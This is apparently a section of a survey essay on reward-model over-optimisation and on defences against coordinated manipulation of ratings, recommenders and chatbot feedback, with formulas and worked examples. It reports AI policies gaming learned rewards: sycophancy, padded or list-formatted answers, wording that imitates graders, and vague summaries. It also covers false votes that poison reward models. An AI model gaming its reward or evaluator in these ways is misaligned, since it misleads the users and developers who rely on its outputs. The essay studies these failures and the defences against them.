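The gold model, which stands in for people, makes its own errors. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy ranked highest among ten samples was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, the top-ranked answer was about tornadoes and had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was about potholes and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment therefore measures how far a proxy departs from another model. It doesn't measure the gap between that model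 and what people want, or the gap between people's reactions and good answers. The Meta hearts case suffered more from the second gap.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement-learning formula to results from methods that train the policy directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Over-optimisation still occurred after correcting for answer length, a common shortcut.

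### How much movement the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no neat rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the reward model and K is the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. Whichever of the two quantities is smaller limits the gain.

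Their theory assumes that the quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy with KL divergence K can then gain at most σ√(2K), however much it knows. The data impose another limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and only a fraction p of these will suit a given prompt, so the policy can do no better than pick the best of about 2pM responses. The best of many normal draws improves very slowly as their number increases. Together, the limits give

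gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

If p is 1%, 100,000 comparisons allow a gain of up to 3.9σ, and a million allow up to 4.5σ. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum gain by only 14%. The KL divergence at which the two limits meet rises from 7.6 to 9.9, so in best-of-n selection, ten times as much data justifies trying about ten times as many samples.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score that each reached in best-of-n selection. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. √log M had a clearer advantage over log M for the larger proxies.

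The fits of 97% to 99% reported in the abstract come from tests with noise-free labels. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, the fits fell to between 95% and 96%. Because each prompt contributed 300 comparisons, larger datasets also had a greater variety of prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit of larger datasets may therefore have come from variety.

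The advice on how far to move a policy is based mainly on the theory, because the fits concern the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs. The proof assumes that the proxy is the best possible estimate from its data. Optimising such a proxy too hard wastes effort but doesn't lower expected quality, so the theory is better at explaining why gains level off than why they reverse. A developer would also need to know p, which is hard to measure in practice. Aouad and colleagues applied selection and a mathematical version of KL-penalised training to outputs they had already sampled. They used no human preferences and trained no policies.

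*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the loss from optimising a proxy reward model instead of the true reward depends on the proxy's mean squared error and on the inverse of the KL penalty, so the same error causes a larger loss when the penalty is weaker. This result assumes that the proxy's errors average to zero. A systematic bias towards confident or flattering answers would violate that assumption.

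Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance and that general-purpose AI therefore needs a limit on optimisation. Gao's successful prediction shows that the curve can be regular enough to extrapolate, but the researchers could measure the gold score while fitting it. A chatbot developer can approximate that measurement by asking people to judge outputs during training, and can stop when quality falls. This depends on how well those people judge, and a developer can override their doubts, as OpenAI did when it launched the sycophantic GPT-4o.

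### Why the tail of the error matters

Best-of-n selection with 1,000 samples typically returns an output from around the top thousandth of the score distribution. A reward model's accuracy on ordinary outputs is weak evidence of its accuracy on outputs that score this high. The quality of the selected output depends on whether outputs get such scores mainly because they are good or mainly because the reward model overrates them.

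Suppose that the learned reward is the sum of true quality and an independent error, and both follow normal distributions with the same spread. On average, half of any rise in the learned reward is then a real improvement, so quality keeps rising with the reward, but more slowly. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, quality eventually fell, which they attribute mainly to outputs that moved beyond the range of the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers might be better throughout that range, and the reward model would keep scoring them higher even after extra length had stopped helping.

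Independent error can also cancel the improvement if it has a heavy tail, which means that the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential function. For example, an output's learned reward might be 10 standard deviations of quality above average. If quality and error are both normal with the same spread, each most likely contributed 5. If the density of large errors instead falls with only the fourth power of their size, an error of 10 with average quality is more than 10,000 times as likely as an even split, so the highest-scoring outputs are the ones with the largest errors.

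*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty can't rule out a large rise in learned reward with almost no change in true quality. Suppose the chance that the starting model's output has a learned reward above t is 1/t³. If a policy raised the chance of a reward above 100 from one in a million to one in 100, its average reward would rise by about 1.5, with a KL divergence of 0.08. Raising the chance of a reward above 10,000 to one in 10,000 would give the same gain with a KL divergence under 0.002. A policy can reach any average reward with almost no KL divergence by aiming for ever rarer outputs. It behaves like the starting model nearly all the time, so if true quality has a light tail, average quality hardly changes.

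When the reward's error is light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the penalty by lowering β always raises expected quality. This is because the best penalised policy multiplies each output's probability by exp(r/β), which in this case splits into one part for quality and another for error.

The heavy-tailed result shows that bad policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will produce them. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL divergence would more likely grow together during training. Best-of-n selection is less exposed to the problem because it can't make any output more than n times as likely as before. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

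Kwa and colleagues also tested two open reward models. The larger model's scores for 16,000 chatbot answers looked approximately normal, which suggests a light tail. An automated search for high-scoring text found only sequences that the chatbot would almost never write. Using the best of them 1% of the time would have added 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.02 or 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, so more extreme errors may exist.

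If the errors in real reward models are light-tailed and independent of quality, quality should not decline as it did in Gao's experiment. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. They give an example in which errors average zero at every level of quality but vary widely only among mediocre outputs. Selecting for higher and higher scores then leads back to mediocre outputs, even though every tail is light.

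*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) turns this idea into an estimate of when decline sets in. It gives the scores of correct and wrong answers separate normal distributions, with means μ_c and μ_w and standard deviations σ_c and σ_w. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, selection helps at first and hurts later. The highest-scoring wrong answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at about

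n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)]

For a difference in means of 1, n* is about 260 if the standard deviations differ by 0.3, but only about 7 if they differ by 0.5. The formula gives only a rough scale for the best n, and small errors in measuring the standard deviations can change n* greatly.

The score distribution alone doesn't show which kind of answer is most common among the highest scores. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses the distribution's shape near its maximum to decide how strongly to favour high scores for each prompt. But in the opening example, the scores 0.62 and 0.64 don't show that the higher one belongs to the worse output. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proposes checking scores against true results within a fixed set of outputs, which requires labelled outcomes.

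Reinforcement learning can also suffer from errors in the learned reward of outputs ranked below the top. According to *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), a bad output can slow training if its learned reward lies between the policy's current average and the reward of the best output, because the policy may drift towards it and stall there. If C had a learned reward of 0.58, best-of-n sampling with a large n would still select A, but reinforcement learning might spend a long time on C.

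### Optimisers and coordinated groups

An optimiser can find outputs that score better than they deserve without any accounts, votes or corrupted data, but it does need repeated access to the score. Aouad and colleagues' evaluation used about a million outputs, and a training algorithm normally gets an exact score for each output immediately. Members of a coordinated group usually see only a rank or a view count, often after a delay. If they could query the score freely, they could search in the same way without casting a false vote.

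This kind of search doesn't have to change the model's parameters. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a test by Wahi in which an automated change to a prompt raised a score for the model's explanations from 23% to 80%. The explanations imitated the expected wording, but the model was no more precise at identifying defects.

Learned models are easier to game where honest feedback is sparse. This helps coordinated groups on subjects that few users vote on, and it helps optimisers on kinds of output that annotators rarely compared.

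A coordinated group changes the reward model's score for a target it has chosen, which can be something honest feedback would never have favoured. Optimisation changes what the language model produces and leaves the reward model's scores alone. Without corrupted data, it can only move the language model towards outputs that the reward model already favours. This might make a chatbot flattering or long-winded, but it isn't aimed at promoting a particular product or political claim.

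Optimisation can also greatly increase the effect of a group's false votes. Suppose that 1,000 honest people compare A with C, and 505 prefer A. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to these votes scores A 0.02 higher than C. Eleven false votes for C, just over 1% of the new total, reverse the order. If C stays ahead of B, the false votes lower expected quality by about 0.03 when a developer picks the highest-scoring of four samples, and by 0.43 when the developer picks from 100.

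A platform may find a coordinated group through its accounts or voting patterns, but an optimiser working from honest data leaves no suspicious users to find. However, the developer controls the optimiser and can reduce n or stop training, while a group can change tactics when a platform blocks it. This difference could narrow. Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately and expected that more capable models might break their formulas. Wang and colleagues warn that policies and evaluators trained in repeated rounds can develop the same blind spots, and that a policy may learn to game the evaluator.

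Repeated rounds can nevertheless reduce ordinary over-optimisation, because the developer collects feedback on the policy's latest outputs and trains a new reward model each time. Gao and colleagues calculate that, if α and β stay constant, splitting a distance d into k rounds adds β · d · log k to the gold score. At the distance where a single round would peak, four rounds would more than double the gain. They expect this relationship to break down if the rounds become too short, and repeated rounds don't remove the loss from independent noise. Each round also gives a coordinated group another opportunity to supply false votes.

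## Whether diversity limits and delayed weighting carry over

A platform can protect a score by limiting how much any source of feedback counts, or by waiting to weight feedback until it knows more about it. Some versions of these defences have mathematical guarantees, but the guarantees depend on how many accounts one person can control and on whether the platform later learns which ratings were right. A defence that works for film ratings may therefore fail for chatbot votes.

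### Raters who have to earn influence

*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) summarises the influence limiter, an algorithm that combines both defences. It applies to a recommender that predicts how much one person, the target, will like an item. Each time another user's rating changes the prediction, the system records the change. If the target later rates the item, the system calculates whether the change made the prediction more or less accurate and adjusts that user's credit to match. The harm a user can do on the next item is limited to the credit they have earned so far plus a small allowance, c/n, where n is the number of fake accounts the designers want to withstand and c is the total damage they will accept, measured as added prediction error.

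With c = 1 and n = 100, every new account starts with an allowance of 0.01. An account whose ratings have improved predictions by 0.5 in total can later worsen them by at most 0.51. Its net damage is therefore at most 0.01, and a hundred such accounts can do at most 1 between them. A user gains the most influence by rating honestly, because only accurate ratings earn credit.

Honest newcomers start with the same tiny allowance, so the system discards some of the information in their ratings. Resnick and Sami proved that the information lost from each honest rater grows no faster than log(n/c). With c = 1, preparing for 10,000 fake accounts instead of 100 only doubles log(n/c). They also proved that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case, because a system needs many ratings to distinguish an informed person from a random guesser. If an attacker can create unlimited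 accounts, the only safe system discards everybody's ratings.

The guarantee limits total damage but not the damage to any one item. An attacker could earn credit by accurately rating films that nobody is trying to promote, then use all of it on one film. The guarantee also covers only the immediate effect of a rating. An attacker who can foresee how today's rating will alter later predictions might do more harm, and Resnick and Sami leave that problem open.

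The influence limiter works because the target's own later rating provides a standard that attackers don't control. Community Notes has no equivalent. X checks its raters against the final decisions on notes, but in the simulation by Truong and colleagues, a large enough group could change those decisions. Chatbot feedback usually lacks such a standard too, because someone who asks about an obscure animal will rarely come back to report that the answer was false.

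### Recommenders that learn from wrong predictions

A recommender can also limit manipulation without keeping a record for each rater. Yan and Van Roy (2018), in *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems*, proved this for a class of recommenders they call linear. Such a system learns one pattern of tastes from honest profiles and another from manipulated ones, and its overall model is the average of the two, weighted by the number of profiles behind each. After a user has rated m products,

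distortion ≤ (1/m) · ln(1/(1 − r))

where r is the manipulated share of the profiles. Distortion is the KL divergence between the predictions made with and without the manipulated data, averaged over those m products.

The bound falls as m grows because the user's own ratings show which pattern fits. For example, if manipulators supply 10% of the profiles and each rating the user gives is twice as likely under the honest pattern, the odds in favour of the honest pattern start at 9 to 1 and double with every rating. After five ratings they are 288 to 1, so the manipulated data have almost no weight.

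If a system predicts likes and dislikes correctly 80% of the time, and manipulators supply 10% of the profiles, the bound guarantees an average accuracy of at least about 75% once a user has rated 21 products. If manipulators supply half of the profiles, the same guarantee requires about 139 ratings. The bound holds even when manipulators coordinate and know all the honest data.

Again, predictions for a single product can be distorted much more than the average. A shilling profile can match honest profiles on everything except the item it promotes. The other ratings of the user whose preference is being predicted then provide no evidence against the shilling profile, so the manipulated 10% of profiles keep their full weight for that item and can raise the predicted chance of a like by up to ten percentage points. Yan and Van Roy acknowledge that their result gives no guarantee for individual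 products, which are what a seller or a fan group usually cares about.

Many recommenders aren't linear, including nearest-neighbour systems, which base their predictions on the users most similar to the target user. In an example Yan and Van Roy constructed for such a system, every fake profile copies an honest one and fills its gaps with false ratings. The fake profiles remain among the closest matches however many products the target user rates, so the distortion never falls.

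Yan and Van Roy also tested three recommenders on 200,000 Netflix ratings of 500 films. They treated 4,000 users as honest and added fake profiles that made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data. Each fake profile promoted half of the films. The distortion stayed below the bound in a linear system and an approximately linear one, but far exceeded it in the nearest-neighbour system, which also made the least accurate predictions for users with long histories. Robustness therefore didn't require sacrificing accuracy in this comparison, although Yan and Van Roy concede that none of the three was accurate enough to compete with Netflix's own system. The bound doesn't cover the transformers that now rank posts and songs.

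A system can limit each user's influence without requiring agreement across the whole community. The protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent user, and its guarantee holds for every group of honest users at the same time, including groups with incompatible tastes. Community Notes can't offer this guarantee because it has to make a single decision about each note for everyone.

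### Labellers who misreport what they want

Training a chatbot on human preferences is also difficult because honest labellers may want different things. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, studied labellers who misreport their preferences to get a policy they like better. They call a training method strategyproof if no labeller can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

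One of their examples has two labellers and two answers. The first answer is worth 0.5 to each labeller, while the second is worth 0.75 to one and nothing to the other. A method that maximises the total should choose the first answer, which scores 1.0 against 0.75. But if the labeller who likes the second answer pretends that the first is worthless, the totals become 0.5 and 0.75, and the second answer wins. In the worst case, one dishonest labeller can make an existing method's policy almost arbitrarily bad.

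Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a strategyproof method, one that gives labellers nothing to gain by misreporting, can in the worst case achieve no more than 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction among k labellers. The proof uses a classic result about voting, which implies that every fully strategyproof rule either always follows one particular voter or always chooses between the same two options, and so ignores most of what people want.

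To get a better policy, the paper's own method leaves labellers a small incentive to lie. It estimates how much each labeller values each feature of an answer, takes the median across labellers, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. For instance, five labellers might value detail at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. If the last one reports 100 instead of 2, the mean jumps from 0 to 19.6 but the median stays at 0.

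With enough labellers and enough comparisons from each, this method approaches the best policy, and the gain from lying shrinks towards zero. This result holds only if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the policy can adjust each feature independently, and every labeller's comparisons cover the full range of possible policies. Neural reward models are not weighted sums of known features. Paid annotators might make enough comparisons to reveal their individual preferences, but most people who click a thumbs-up button probably don't.

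### One person, one account

All these guarantees weaken when one person controls many accounts. In the median example, two extra accounts reporting 100 would move the median from 0 to 1, and six would move it to 100. Strategyproofness, as Kleine Buening and colleagues define it, covers only a labeller who acts alone, so a group might still gain by misreporting together. The influence limiter needs a limit on the number of fake accounts, and the linear recommender's bound depends on those accounts' share of the data.

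Identity checks can make extra accounts harder to create, but they don't make the members of a coordinated group independent. The fans who reorder their playlists are different people with one account each. To cap their joint influence, a platform would have to recognise the group from its behaviour, and would risk penalising people who simply share a taste. Community Notes infers independence from rating histories, which the simulated accounts in *Gaming Consensus* could shape.

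Two of the defences in earlier cases work without identifying a coordinated group. Population sample filtering in Community Notes gives weight to raters whom X chose to ask, and personal thresholds for the "Not Interested" button prevent anyone's reports from setting another person's filter. The first could plausibly work for a chatbot, whose developer could ask a random sample of users to judge an answer instead of learning from whoever clicks. As in Community Notes, this would make it harder for a group to cast false votes, because most of its accounts would never receive the question. Personal thresholds carry over less well because a developer usually trains one model for everybody.

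### Several reward models instead of several people

An optimiser has no accounts to cap, so the nearest equivalent to an input diversity limit is to require an output to score well on several reward models. If the models make different errors, an output that one overrates will get a lower score from another.

In the three-output example, the developer's reward model overrated C, the worst output. Suppose the developer adds a second reward model and uses the lower of the two scores for each output.

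| Output | True quality | First reward | Second reward, different errors | Lower score | Second reward, same error | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

If the second model rates C correctly, A ranks first, and the expected true quality of the best of 100 samples rises from 0.47 to 0.90. If the second model also overrates C, the ranking doesn't change, and quality stays at 0.47.

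Averaging the two scores is less strict than taking the lower one. In the first version of the example, the average also puts A first, at 0.61 against 0.53 for C. But if the first model had scored C at 0.90, C would win with an average of 0.66, even though its lower score would still be only 0.42. The drawback of taking the lower score is that an unfairly low score from one model is enough to keep a good output from winning.

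Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested both rules in an early experiment. They followed the design of Gao and colleagues, using a large "gold" model in place of human judges. They trained five proxy reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the data. In one version, they also reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement between people.

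In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 samples, quality never declined when selection used the lowest of the five scores or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With the noisy labels, the plain average led to over-optimisation. The final gold score was up to about 75% higher with an ensemble than with a single reward model. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and disagreement-penalty rules reduced over-optimisation on their own and prevented it when combined with a small KL penalty. A single model needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered the final quality.

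Coste and colleagues state that the lowest-score rule works as long as at least one model does not overestimate the true reward. Their design makes this condition easier to meet. Random label errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, and, as in Gao's experiments, a flaw that the gold model shares can't appear in the results.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences and reached a less optimistic conclusion. To vary the reward models more thoroughly, they trained the underlying language model from scratch with five different random seeds, then fine-tuned each version five times. For each task and model size, this produced 25 reward models with almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

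The models disagreed much more about the outputs that optimisation favours. When two models from different initial training runs each picked the best of 16 outputs, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models from the same initial run were more likely to make the same mistakes.

Combining reward models helped more when the models came from different initial training runs. In a test on summaries of Reddit posts, summaries selected by one reward model beat the unoptimised policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models from the same initial run and to 90% with five from different runs. Taking the lowest of the models' scores generally did slightly worse than the other rules for combining them, but slightly better with smaller models.

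Those percentages come from a larger reward model trained on the same preferences, so it may have learned some of the same errors. Eisenstein and colleagues found more reward hacking during reinforcement learning when the judge was a language model that had not seen the preference data. The ensembles still did better than single models.

The researchers then looked for behaviors that persisted with the more varied ensemble. About 8% of chatbot answers in the human preference data were in list format, compared with roughly half after training. Summaries became twice as long and copied more of the original post. When the training rewarded factual accuracy instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, since a vague summary contains fewer claims to get wrong.

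Eisenstein and colleagues attribute these failures to agreement among the reward models. That fits the summaries, which grew longer whichever reward model the researchers used. But only three of the five models, when used alone, led to lists at about the same rate as the ensemble. The ensemble averaged the models' scores, so a stricter rule for combining them might have reduced the use of lists.

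An ensemble detects an error only when its models disagree. Far from the training data, the models may all extend the same pattern in the same direction, and their agreement then looks like confidence. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) puts three scoring layers on one shared network so that the ensemble needs fewer computing resources. Averaged over three training runs per method, this reduced over-optimisation compared with a single reward model. But a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model was again used to judge the results, so the experiments don't show whether the three layers share errors that people would notice. Sharing a network also removes the source of variety that helped most in Eisenstein's experiments.

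Combining reward models in this way also gives little protection against feedback poisoning. Every model learns from the same votes, so a group's false votes for C would affect them all. A developer could train each model on votes from different people, and a group would then need accounts in every subset to affect them all. But each model would have less data, and Coste and colleagues gave every model the full dataset because training on less produced worse models.

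### What a platform can remove during a wait

Delay works against fake accounts if the platform finds them before it counts their signals. Suppose a seller delivers 100 fake likes to a post that is 50 likes behind an honest rival. If the platform removes 96% of the fake likes during the wait, four count and the rival keeps its lead. If it removes 20%, 80 count and the promoted post moves ahead. If it removes none, the wait only postpones the promoted post's gain.

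A 96% removal rate is possible for accounts, but in the purchase experiments VKontakte still had most of the fake engagement in place after up to five weeks.

Delayed weighting also holds back honest likes. If interest in a news post halves every day, an eighth remains after three days and practically nothing after five weeks. A song that people will play for years loses much less. The platform can keep showing the post and rank it on other information in the meantime, but it can't respond quickly if the post becomes popular for good reasons. The best waiting time therefore depends on how fast the platform can detect fake activity compared with how fast the item loses value.

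A delay can also help by giving other people time to respond. In the simulation by Fujisaki and Yang, five honest reviews were enough to make a false rating almost harmless, and the stabilisation period in Community Notes serves a similar purpose. Waiting for a set number of honest ratings may therefore work better than waiting for a set number of days, since an item that few people rate can still have no honest feedback after a month.

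Neither benefit applies strongly to the playlist campaign. The fans' accounts are real, so an account check finds nothing to remove, and their playlists look the same after a month. Votes that plant false claims in a chatbot already have no effect until the next round of training. A longer delay would help if the developer used the time to check the claims or the accounts, but it is unlikely to bring in honest votes on an invented animal.

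### Why the later signal has to be better

Delay alone doesn't stop an optimiser. In the three-output example, C's learned reward will still be 0.64 next week, so selection will return the same output. Delay also can't restore information lost in scoring. Wang and colleagues describe reward models as compressing many human values into one score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated argument may score the same.

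A later signal can help if it measures something closer to true quality. Suppose a developer asks users a week later whether an answer worked, and the average ratings are 0.8 for A and 0.5 for C. If the later rating has weight w and the original reward has weight 1 − w, A overtakes C once w exceeds about 6%. A small weight is enough because the original model scored the two outputs almost equally. But if the later ratings were 0.5 for A and 0.6 for C, no weight would put A first.

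The second possibility is realistic, because later behaviour can reward the same flaws as an immediate reaction. The hearts that led Meta's chatbot to say needless goodbyes also predicted later activity. In the simulations by Zhu and colleagues, selecting answers only for user agreement raised predicted return visits nearly as much as the full reward did. People may come back because a chatbot helped them or because it flattered them, and a count of return visits includes both.

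Wang and colleagues point out that even in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the final answer, rewarding correct answers ignores how the model reached them. A model can therefore earn the reward by guessing or by inventing its reasoning.

Late outcomes are also hard to use in training, because an optimiser may score a million outputs, most of which never reach a user. The developer has to train a model to predict the later outcome and use its predictions instead. That model is another learned reward, with its own errors for the optimiser to exploit. Late outcomes from real users are more useful for occasionally checking a policy than for scoring outputs during training.

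How well delayed weighting works against coordinated groups depends largely on who supplies the later outcome. In the influence limiter, it comes from the target, whom the attacker doesn't control. If a platform instead counted whether the people who liked a post returned to it, an attacker could have its Sybil accounts return.

### Evidence for each case

None of the studies in these eight cases tested whether a defence that had worked in one setting also worked in another. The closest links are theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapted the median rule from voting theory to language-model training. They also describe a scheme by Hao and Duan that gives more weight over time to the most accurate labeller. This scheme resembles the influence limiter and also needs some way to establish who was accurate.

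In the table, "tested" means a study measured some form of the defence on data or in a simulation, whether or not the defence succeeded. "Argued" means the support comes from a theorem, a cost estimate or reasoning about the mechanism, and "untested" means these studies provide neither a measurement nor an argument.

| Case | Input diversity limit | Delayed signal weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Bought likes and views | Untested | Argued, from a simulation of star ratings |
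| Playlist campaigns and fake profiles | Tested on fake film profiles, where linear recommenders limited average distortion; untested on real fans | Argued for fake profiles, through the influence limiter; untested on real fans |
| "Not Interested" reports | Tested on Kuaishou data, where personal thresholds greatly reduced the damage | Untested |
| Community Notes | Tested, and simulated agreement could defeat the core rule; argued for population sample filtering | Argued; X uses a wait but its documentation gives no measured benefit |
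| Chatbot leaderboard | Argued, through cost estimates for limits on each account | Argued, through a minimum number of votes before a model appears |
| Votes that plant false claims | Argued, through the median rule for labellers under strict assumptions | Untested |
| Training on thumbs-up and hearts | Untested | Argued; simulated return visits also rewarded agreement |
| Optimisation against a learned reward | Tested with several reward models, which helped but kept shared errors | Argued; waiting has no effect without a better signal |
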